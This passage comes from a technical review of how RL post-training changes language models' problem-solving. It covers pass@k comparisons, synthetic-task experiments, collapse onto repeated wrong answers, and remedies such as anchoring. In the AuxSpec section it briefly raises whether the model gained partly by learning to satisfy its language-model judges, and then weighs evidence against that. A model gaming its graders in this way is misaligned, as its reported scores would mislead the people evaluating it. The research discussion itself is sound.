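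- **Finishing** is the part that comes from completing more or fewer answers within the token limit.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more or less often once an answer is complete.
- **Reach** is what the RL-trained model scores on problems that its starting model completed and got wrong all eight times, minus what the starting model scores on problems where the reverse happened.

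Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 76.5%. If there is no reach, finishing accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.85, or 25.5 of the 28.5 points gained. Reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 3 points, so very little of the gain comes from better finished answers.

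At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers made up 82% of the combined size of the finishing and reliability changes. The share was 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500. These figures count losses as well as gains, because some RL-trained models wrote longer answers than their starting models and finished fewer of them.

Starting models could often solve the problems on which RL-trained models had outscored them when given a higher token limit. Shan Yang selected problems on which an RL-trained model finished more often and scored higher than its starting model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On fresh samples at that limit, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. For problems selected at 8,000 tokens, a higher limit raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, still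 below the RL-trained models' 65%.

Reliability mattered more at the token limit each model had used in training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that limit. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added 0.2. In the other four pairs, finishing more answers added an average of 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. Some of the measured reliability came from the grading. When language models compared answers to 40 problems where RL had helped, 12 of the differences were only in the answer's form or the grader's marking.

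Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of the four problem sets (two physics sets, MATH-500 and a set of recent contest problems). Longer training didn't predict greater reach.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still gets all eight answers wrong 66% of the time. Subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved removes much of this noise from the average but doesn't show which individual wins are real. Shan Yang therefore examined 144 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at 121 of these problems and solved 87. Most of the remaining wins either weren't reproduced when the models answered again or came from differences in the form of the answer. Only five of the 144 cases (3.5%) were confirmed as problems where the starting model got the physics wrong every time.

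The definition of reach also leaves out some possible new abilities. If a starting model never answers a problem correctly but runs out of tokens in at least one of eight attempts, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in pairs whose starting models usually finished, and about a third in the other pairs. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those that the RL-trained models got right. If these problems counted towards reach, the reach figure would stay below 2 points for most models but rise to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a longer-trained successor to the ProRL model.

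Because reach is measured in pass@1, a problem that the RL-trained model solves once in eight attempts adds only an eighth as much to it as one the model always solves. The limit of 2.1 points therefore shows that new problems contribute little to these models' reported scores, but it doesn't show how many problems have gone from impossible to barely possible.

### A model that did solve many more problems

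*AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) reports a much larger gain on a less familiar task. Its models read a description of a programming problem and write a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The specification defines which inputs are valid and what counts as a correct output. The starting model was Qwen3.8-27B after SFT on about 19,500 examples, and RL raised its pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

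The RL-trained model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts per problem up to 256. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. With eight attempts, it solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained model alone solved 33 problems and the starting model alone solved one, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

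This doesn't prove that the starting model could never solve those 33 problems. It was still improving, but by less each time k doubled. The last three doublings added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If the gains kept shrinking at the latest rate, further sampling would add only about 5 points, not enough to close the 10.6-point gap. More samples would be needed to confirm this rough extrapolation.

Language-model judges helped decide which specifications to accept and also contributed to the reward, so part of the measured gain may come from the model learning to satisfy the judges. Two results suggest that this was not the main cause. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the RL-trained models and confirmed 90. The model also improved on Verina, a separate benchmark that uses test cases to check specifications against expert-written ones. With test cases in the prompt, its pass@1 rose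 from 57.3% to 91.9% after training.

This model may have gained so much partly because answers earned partial credit for stages such as compiling and running the tests. In 37% of the groups for specification writing, no answer passed every stage, so a 0/1 reward would have given no signal. With partial credit, the rewards still varied in 87.9% of those groups. The starting model was also weak at the task, which left more to gain than on the mathematics benchmarks.

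RL may also have restored abilities that SFT had damaged. SFT reduced the model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 84.1% to 31.0%, and RL on specifications and code brought it back up to 69.3%. The original model could reason well but rarely wrote an acceptable specification, with a pass@4 of 14.3%. SFT made it better at the format, and part of what RL did may have been to combine that improvement with the original model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the original model at k = 256, so their comparison shows only what RL added to the fine-tuned model. Controlled tests, in which researchers know exactly which skills a model has seen, are better suited to showing whether RL can create a new skill.

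### A checklist for comparing a model before and after RL

1. Compare the RL-trained model with the exact model that RL started from, on the same problems and with a prompt that works well for both.
2. Use a token limit at least as high as the one in training. Report how many answers each model fails to finish, and check whether a higher limit changes the result.
3. Take at least as many samples per problem as the largest k in the claim, then spend any remaining computation on more problems.
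4. Compare the models problem by problem, and put one uncertainty band around the whole difference curve. Claim a crossover only if the band shows both an early lead and a later loss.
5. Count the problems that only the RL-trained model solved and those that only the starting model solved. Sample both groups again before calling any of them new or lost.
6. Read some of the correct answers, particularly on problems where a guess could succeed, and check that the grader isn't rejecting correct answers because of their form.

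## Can RL teach a skill that the starting model never shows?

An answer can be new to a model because its probability is zero, because its probability is so small that the answer never turns up in practice, or because it combines skills that the model has only used separately. RL can't reinforce an answer whose probability is zero, but language models give every answer some probability, so the disagreement is over rare answers and new combinations. Researchers have tested both with invented tasks, which let them control much of what a model learns before RL.

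### The support argument

For a given problem, a model's support is the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash?* that RL can't add to this set. In their proof, the model never samples an answer with zero probability, so that answer contributes nothing to the update at each training step, and they conclude that its probability stays at zero. It follows that, as k grows without limit, the RL-trained model's pass@k can't end up above the starting model's.

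Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model already gives every correct answer a nonzero probability, so the theorem rules out none of them. The pass@k result doesn't rule any out either, because pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any model with a positive success rate.

Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's empirical support as the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold ε, chosen so that sampling would probably find them. According to a second theorem, RL can't add to this set either. An answer below the threshold never appears among the successes that RL reinforces, so its probability can rise only when RL lowers the probability of wrong answers and the remaining answers gain. They calculate that this indirect gain can multiply the answer's probability by at most e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T is the answer's length in tokens and K is the number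 of updates. They then let ε shrink towards zero while this factor stays fixed, so the product of the two, which is the most the answer's probability can reach, becomes negligible.

In a real training run, ε doesn't shrink and the factor can be very large. With a step size of one in a million, 10,000 tokens and 2,000 updates, it is e^40, or more than 10^17. A factor that large would allow a one-in-a-billion answer to become nearly certain.

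A more serious problem is that the argument assumes an unsampled answer does not become more likely when RL reinforces other answers. That assumption suits a model that stores a separate probability for every answer, but a language model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems can raise the probability of a rare answer to a harder one above the threshold.

Wu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence than their theorems. They sampled up to 16,384 answers per problem from released models, and their results resemble the comparisons in the previous section. ProRL v2 and its starting model both solved 2,388 problems, ProRL v2 alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. They also compared the first ProRL model with the starting model on 2024 AIME problems that neither solved. The ProRL model gave Claude Sonnet 4's solutions a probability of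 about 1 in 15 per token, while the starting model gave them about 1 in 9. Part of that gap may come from writing style. These results show that RL as developers usually practise it makes few new problems solvable, but they don't rule out that RL could do more.

### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

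The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They showed it the function's code, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the code removed from the prompt. They then ran RL with a 0/1 reward on problems that named some of the functions without defining them, and tested the model on problems that used the other functions.

RL on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If it had applied two functions in turn with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems. It solved fewer than 25% of them, and almost none with three or more functions, so it rarely chained functions that it could apply individually.

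RL on two-function problems raised accuracy on new two-function problems to 64%. It also raised accuracy from about 5% to nearly 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never trained on problems that long. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems completely ignored the nesting. Afterwards, none did, and the most common error was a mistake in applying a single function.

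On problems with five functions, a model trained with RL on a mixture of one-function and two-function problems had a higher pass@k than its starting model, and its lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with roughly 1,000. On the one-function and two-function problems, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as k grew.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game from an earlier section. Yuan and colleagues taught a model basic Countdown along with the string functions, then trained it with RL on string problems only. Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles was about 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single functions and 35% after RL that included two-function problems. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely.

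SFT on the model's own correct answers did much worse than RL on the same two-function problems. Over repeated rounds, it reached only 15% on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three. This comparison doesn't show what SFT on well-written solutions would achieve.

It is also unclear how new the skill was. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly contained a lot of code with nested functions. The starting model must also have solved some two-function problems, because the RL run discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward and would otherwise have had nothing to learn from. RL seems to have made the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. More surprisingly, the improvement extended to longer chains of functions, where the starting model nearly always failed.

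### Models that have never combined the skills

RL works less well when the starting model has no experience of chaining steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned to solve single algebra problems through SFT didn't improve at all when RL trained it on chains of three to five of them. The same RL produced large gains when SFT had also included some two-part chains.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four string functions. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. A short phase of SFT on composed examples reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%, with half the training tokens of the direct run. Qu (2026) also finds in *Primitives and Paths* that models can master every component and still gain nothing from RL if they never sample a complete solution.

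*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings, but a difference in the length of the training problems could explain this. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on the shortest possible chains, which their model sometimes solved. The RL problems in *Select and Improve* had at least three parts, so a model that never chained steps would rarely, if ever, have earned a reward.

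### Building shortcuts

Nobody can list everything Llama saw in pretraining, so Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a string-rewriting game. Each rule let the model replace a short string with a single letter, or the reverse. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

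The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest sets, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. Single steps dominated at first. Valid shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations, and they outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own correct answers improved scores faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who could check every step against the rules, found that SFT produced many invalid shortcuts. An answer can contain an illegal step and still end on the right letter, and SFT trains the model to copy the whole answer, including that step. GRPO also trains on wrong answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in right answers. This may help explain the poor SFT results in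 Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

But RL reliably produced shortcuts only if the pretraining data often contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers scattered the reductions but kept their total number about the same, RL produced far fewer shortcuts.

They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They used SFT to teach it single steps and again set a token limit that made shortcuts necessary. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits too long for single steps, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that neither SFT nor RL had required.

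These problems were hard because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting models could presumably have solved many of them one step at a time. RL taught the small model a procedure that was absent from its pretraining data, but the procedure was a shorter way to get answers that could also be reached through longer chains of known steps.

### Long flat periods and sudden success

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that a model couldn't solve at all. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by their strips of coloured tape. The researchers turned the game into a small new programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours.

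Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 HAS test problems, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. GRPO with a 0/1 reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but complete solutions remained below 1% of answers. When they switched back to the 0/1 reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

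RL speeds up as correct answers become more common, so the sudden rise could have happened without a sudden insight. Each training step used 768 answers. A typical step would contain at most one correct answer at a success rate of 0.1%, and about 38 at 5%.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. But the model in DELTA was failing on the training problems themselves until the jump, so the two effects probably have different causes, even though their curves look alike.

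You can't tell from a flat training curve whether a jump is coming. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the partial-credit score rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. The HAS run looked much the same after 400 steps of 0/1 reward, before its jump. Training on easier puzzles first also enabled the model to learn HAS, but only when those puzzles involved similar pattern matching.

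DELTA also tests how far a new skill carries over to other problems. The researchers trained the same model on six basic kinds of problem that involve writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on new combinations of these, such as a moving container with gravity, rose from almost zero to 60–70%. On the hardest versions of the six kinds, its success rate was in single digits. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat forever. Sun and colleagues suggest that simulation code is easy to combine because one program can include both parts.

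### Controlling everything the model has seen

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how far a model can go beyond its pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

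The starting model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and almost never solved problems with 15 to 20. The researchers trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10 operations, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20.

On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to 100% in the starting model. Training on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15–20 operations. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. These gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or too far beyond the pretraining range.

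Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why studies of RL disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar tasks. The explanation fits the controlled experiments well, but nobody can check it directly on released models without knowing their pretraining data.

A second experiment tested how much prior exposure RL needs. The pretraining data included problems of every length set in one context, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. RL then used problems of all lengths in both contexts. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60 points. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens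 is still 100 million tokens, and the threshold could be quite different for a larger model or a richer language.

Mid-training, which here means further training on worked solutions, made RL more effective. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points, and spending most of the budget on RL gave the best results. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending only 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1. Worked solutions were efficient for learning problems of the length they covered, while RL helped more with longer ones.

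### From synthetic tasks to natural ones

The successful experiments share three conditions. The model could already carry out the individual steps. It sometimes found a complete solution early in training, or learned to do so through partial credit. The training problems also required it to combine steps, which practice on separate skills doesn't teach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after RL, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

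Even then, some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the shapes of the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. RL produced shapes that were absent from training, but models mastered expressions with evenly split operations earlier than long, lopsided ones. Among expressions of the same depth, models continued to struggle with those that had most of their operations on the right-hand side.

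RL has an advantage on synthetic tasks because a single procedure often solves every problem in a family, so each success makes the next more likely. Difficult mathematics problems may each need a different idea, so a rare success on one may help little with the others. Sun and colleagues also point out that training on a large mixed collection seldom revisits any particular hard problem, which further delays the first success on it.

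*Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining existing math problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three problems after RL on chains of two, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. This is some evidence that RL can improve the ability to combine solutions in ordinary mathematics as well as in invented games. But the models trained on the original problems already solved many of these chains, so the gains don't show that RL made impossible problems solvable.

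The Lean specification model in the previous section, which had a clear gain at large k, more closely resembles the successful synthetic experiments because its task was unfamiliar, it was trained on the format with SFT, and its reward gave partial credit.

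## Does RL help easy and hard problems equally?

RL affects easy and hard problems differently. On easy problems, it mostly makes a model more consistent. On many hard problems, it raises the success rate several-fold, but the trained model almost never solves a few hard problems that the starting model sometimes solved. An overall score combines these changes into one number, so researchers have followed individual problems through training.

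### Single moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because each position has a limited list of legal moves and a program can check every one. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran GRPO on puzzles with one best move at each turn. The reward was 1 if the model played the whole solution and 0 if any move was wrong.

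The researchers could estimate the probability of every legal move, which isn't possible for maths problems because nobody can list every answer. For each position, they sampled 128 pieces of reasoning from the model and averaged the probabilities it then gave each move. They did this before and during RL for a 50-million-parameter model, then sorted the changes by whether the correct move was among the model's three most probable moves. The table defines the three main categories.

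| Category | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | Correct move in the top three | Correct move still in the top three and more probable |
| Tail discovery | Correct move outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | Correct move in the top three |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Correct move outside the top three | Correct move still outside, while the model's original first choice has become more probable |

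On the easiest of five difficulty levels, ground-truth amplification was the main effect. Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both became more common as the puzzles got harder. In one puzzle from the hardest level, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move, and SFT spread the probability over many moves. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move went from unlikely to most likely, but a different wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

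Tail discovery does not necessarily show that a model has gained a new ability, because the category includes moves that the model could already find with a little repeated sampling. For example, a model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts.

The results count against the idea that RL sharpens the move probabilities in the same way in every position. If it did, raising all the old probabilities to one fixed power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. The best single power, 1.35, removed only 17% of the difference between the old and new distributions. Fitting a separate power for each position removed a median of 49%, but the middle half of positions ranged from 8% to 93%, so sharpening describes the change very well in some positions and hardly at all in others.

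In the larger models, pass@1 rose during RL while pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. The categories suggest that this happened because making an already common move more common adds little to pass@16, and because losses from wrong-mode amplification offset gains from tail discovery on hard puzzles. The models also learned to consider more alternatives at each turn but not to look further ahead, which probably limited their progress on puzzles with long solutions.

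### Equal starting success, different results

A problem's starting success rate doesn't determine which of these effects RL will have on it. Chen Yang found two problems from the 2024 AIME that a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts on each. The ProRL model trained from it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The difference appeared in both halves of ProRL's attempts, with 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and none on the second.

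These two problems are an extreme example of a general pattern. A problem's success rate after RL depends on more than its success rate before. If it depended only on the earlier rate, sampling noise would put about 5% of the 1,060 competition problems outside a 95% range around the curve relating the two rates, but for ProRL, 38% were outside it.

A very steep curve could also separate two problems with 14 successes each, by turning any slight difference in their true success rates into a large one. Yang calculated that the curve would need a slope of at least 5.9 somewhere, more than twice the steepest slope of the best-fitting curve. The required slope also kept growing as Yang used more samples to measure the starting success rates more precisely, whereas a real curve would have a fixed maximum slope.

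Yang repeated the comparison on 20 sets of results covering mathematics, programming and several model families. In all of them, problems that started with equal success rates ended up with rates further apart than chance would explain. One of the models was trained with SFT instead of RL, so the effect is not unique to RL.

### How one attractive error can win

The reweighting formula from an earlier section raises every problem's log-odds of success by the same amount, 1/β, so it can't separate two problems that start level. Yang uses a version in which training also sharpens the starting model by raising each answer's probability to a power a. The best reachable success rate q then satisfies

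ln(q/(1−q)) = a · ln(p/(1−p)) + h + 1/β.

The new term, h, differs between problems. It is the logarithm of one sum divided by another. The first sum is over correct answers, and each term is an answer's share of the total probability of correct answers, raised to the power a. The second is the same sum for wrong answers. If a = 1, both sums equal 1, so h is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If a is greater than 1, a sum is larger when the probability is concentrated on fewer answers, so h is strongly negative when most wrong attempts give the same wrong answer.

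For example, take two problems with p = 0.1, and let a = 2 and 1/β = 3. In both, ten different correct answers each have probability 0.01. In the first problem, 90 different wrong answers also have probability 0.01 each, while in the second, a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.9. For the first problem, h is +2.2 and the success rate rises to 0.69. For the second, h is −2.3 and the success rate falls to 0.024. The reward favours correct answers equally in both problems, but in the second, sharpening favours the dominant wrong answer more strongly.

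The example explains how two equally hard problems can end up with different outcomes, but not fully why a real model stops solving one of them. At the weak penalties developers use, 1/β would far outweigh h at the optimum, but real training doesn't reach that optimum. The formula also treats each complete text as a separate answer, though a model can reach the same wrong number through thousands of different texts. A more complete explanation has to include sampling, because updates from other problems still change the shared weights while the groups of answers sampled for a problem contain no correct one.

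### A small group of collapsed problems

RL can raise a model's average success rate on hard problems while lowering its average pass@k at large k. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so pass@256 is 92% for both. After RL, it solves one 5% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. The average success rate has risen to 2.5%, but the average pass@256 has fallen to about 51%, because pass@256 rose only to nearly 100% on the first problem and fell to about 3% on the second.

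Yang's fits show the same thing in real models. Researchers often summarise RL's effect by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of success before and after training. A slope above 1 means that RL improves easier problems more and lowers success on problems below some starting success rate. When Yang allowed problems with equal starting success to have different results, the slope of the average fell from 1.81 to 0.84 for ProRL and from 1.24 to 0.96 for DeepScaleR. The single lines were steep because they had to fit both the problems that improved and the few whose success rate dropped to zero.

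The lower slopes describe average improvement excluding the extra problems whose success rate drops to zero, which a separate part of the fitted model accounts for. When those problems are included, RL still raises the average success rate on hard problems over most of the range, but at the very hardest levels the average falls slightly below the starting rate.

Most of the loss at large k comes from the spread in results among problems with the same starting success rate. When Yang recalculated the curves as if each problem had ended at the average for its starting level, ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51.

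In the earlier comparison, the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, each failed to solve 33 problems (3.1%) that the starting model had solved. In the other comparisons where the RL-trained model fell behind, it lost at least 1.8% of the problems. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because the starting model had solved about 16 of DeepScaleR's 33 lost problems and 12 of ProRL's only once.

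However, more sampling showed that ProRL had almost completely lost the ability to solve many problems that its starting model could solve. In a separate test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, it initially failed on 22 such problems. After 4,352 attempts at each, it still had not solved 13 of them.

On these problems, the RL-trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts on the competition problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In the test with 16,000 tokens, it made up 88%. In about half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common error. The models nearly always finished their answers, so the token limit did not cause these failures, and Yang found no correct answers that the grader had rejected.

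Yang then tested whether a good start would lead ProRL to the right answer, by having it continue the opening of a correct solution from the starting model. It never succeeded when given up to 128 tokens of the solution. The success rate was 2.3% with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution in most cases. The collapse therefore affected much more than how the model began its solutions. In one probability problem, the model wrote that two regions overlapped, which was the step needed for the correct answer of 179/250. It then wrote that this step might be wrong and returned to 89/125, the answer it gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

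Controlled training gave similar results. In the earlier runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO fell behind the starting model from about k = 200, while SFT stayed ahead throughout. GRPO cut the average number of different final answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4 and raised the share of the most common answer from 51% to about 84%. SFT cut the number of different answers only to 8.6 and raised the share of the most common one to 69%.

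SFT did better at large k but gained less at k = 1, about 12 points compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight. SFT also used written solutions to 1,405 problems, so it had information that GRPO lacked. Changing the group size from 4 to 16, or making the KL penalty ten times weaker, made little difference to how GRPO affected performance on problems of different difficulty.

### Must a gain in pass@1 cost something at large k?

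Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that RL cannot raise pass@1 without lowering pass@k at large k. Liu assumes that a language model has a fixed set of strategies that it uses on all problems, and that each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. RL can change only how often the model uses each strategy. It makes strategies with higher average success more common, so others must become rarer.

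In a hypothetical example with ten problems, one strategy always solves seven and never solves the other three, and a second strategy does the reverse. The starting model uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40%, so pass@1 is 54%. RL raises the first strategy's share to 90%, which lifts pass@1 to 66%. But pass@2 falls from 78% to 75% and pass@10 from 99.8% to 89.5%, because the model now rarely uses the only strategy that solves the other three problems.

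Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. This also holds if other strategies can solve those problems but do so much less often. It can fail if each strategy is only the best one for some problem. In Liu's counterexample, three strategies are each the best on one problem, but moving probability to a strategy that is nearly as good everywhere doesn't lower the success rate on any problem.

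A loss on one problem doesn't guarantee a crossover, so Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. RL then makes those strategies rarer and the hardest problems harder, so the starting model must have the higher pass@k at some sufficiently large k. If a more successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, there may be no crossover. The title's claim that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k is therefore stronger than the theorem.

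The two 7-billion-parameter models from an earlier section don't contradict the theorem, but they don't support the title's claim either. Neither clearly fell behind its starting model up to k = 128. Both failed on some problems that their starting models had solved, as the first part of the theorem predicts, although chance could account for some of those losses. The second assumption may be false for these models, or the crossover may happen beyond k = 128. The theorem implies only that the starting model will eventually win, so no test up to a finite k can refute it.

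The most doubtful part of the theory is its assumption that strategies are fixed. RL can teach a model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes within a strategy, which would raise success on every problem solved with that strategy without making other strategies less common. RL can also combine skills into procedures that the starting model almost never used, as in the string and chess experiments. Liu trained no models and compared the theory only with published curves.

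Liu's model helps explain why the losses happen. In the model, no success rate would fall if every problem had its own weights and training used exact averages instead of samples. A systematic loss at large k must therefore arise because training on some problems affects others, because a finite sample misses correct answers, or both. The remedies below are meant to limit one or both effects.

### Anchoring risky problems to the starting model

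One remedy is to stop training on a problem's rewards when the starting model rarely solves it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a rule called per-problem base anchoring. The rule samples eight answers to each training problem from the starting model, and samples again every 100 steps. If none of the eight is correct, it replaces the problem's usual GRPO update with a KL penalty that keeps the trained model's answers to that problem close to the starting model's.

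Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, using three random seeds. On the test problems, the starting model scored 10.2% on pass@1 and 69.1% on pass@256. Ordinary GRPO brought the average pass@1 to 25.1% and pass@256 to 68.3%, while anchoring brought them to 29.0% and 73.0%. Anchoring's gains over GRPO were nearly the same for all three seeds. On MATH-500, where scores were already high, anchoring added 1.5 points to pass@1 and 0.6 to pass@256.

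Zhou also compared simpler alternatives in single runs. In the table, "risky" problems are those the starting model answered wrong all eight times, which make up about 70% of the training set.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO for 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO stopped after 300 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Anchoring a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
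| Leaving out risky problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchoring risky problems | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Stopping early was the improvement that took the least compute. The last 700 steps of GRPO did not raise pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 1.8 points. Leaving out the risky problems gave just under half the benefit of anchoring them, so anchoring helped partly by avoiding updates on these problems and partly by actively preserving the starting model's answers.

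Anchoring adds about 1% to the number of samples that GRPO already generates, and it needs the starting model to compute the penalty. The larger drawback is that the model gets no direct reward for most of the training problems, including any that it would have learned to solve later in the run. Zhou presents the method as a way to preserve existing solutions, not to find new ones.

The check is also bad at detecting which problems will collapse. A problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time passes only 7.7% of the time, so the rule protects most very hard problems. But Yang's two AIME problems each had 14 successes in 128 attempts, so each would pass about 60% of the time. The rule can't distinguish between the two because it uses only the success rate and ignores whether the wrong answers agree. A check that also counted repeated wrong answers might do better, since on half of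 the collapsed problems the trained model settled on the starting model's most common error.

Zhou reports that after GRPO, the model could no longer solve 654 problems that the starting model rarely solved in one attempt but could solve with many. The paper reports only 91 such losses with anchoring. These figures are hard to trust because another table in the paper lists only 201 losses for GRPO across all problems. The test scores are better evidence that anchoring worked, though they come from one model family.

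### Giving easy problems less weight

Plyusov and colleagues keep every problem in training but reduce the updates from groups in which most answers are correct. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies each advantage by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group. With γ = 0.5, the value that worked best in most of their tests, the multiplier is 0.94 for a group with one correct answer out of eight and 0.35 for a group with seven. This is meant to make each update concentrate less probability on solutions that the model already finds often.

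The table compares F-GRPO with other ways to train Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column covers three tests of other abilities. All the methods used groups of eight unless the table gives another size.

| Method | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tests pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
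| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
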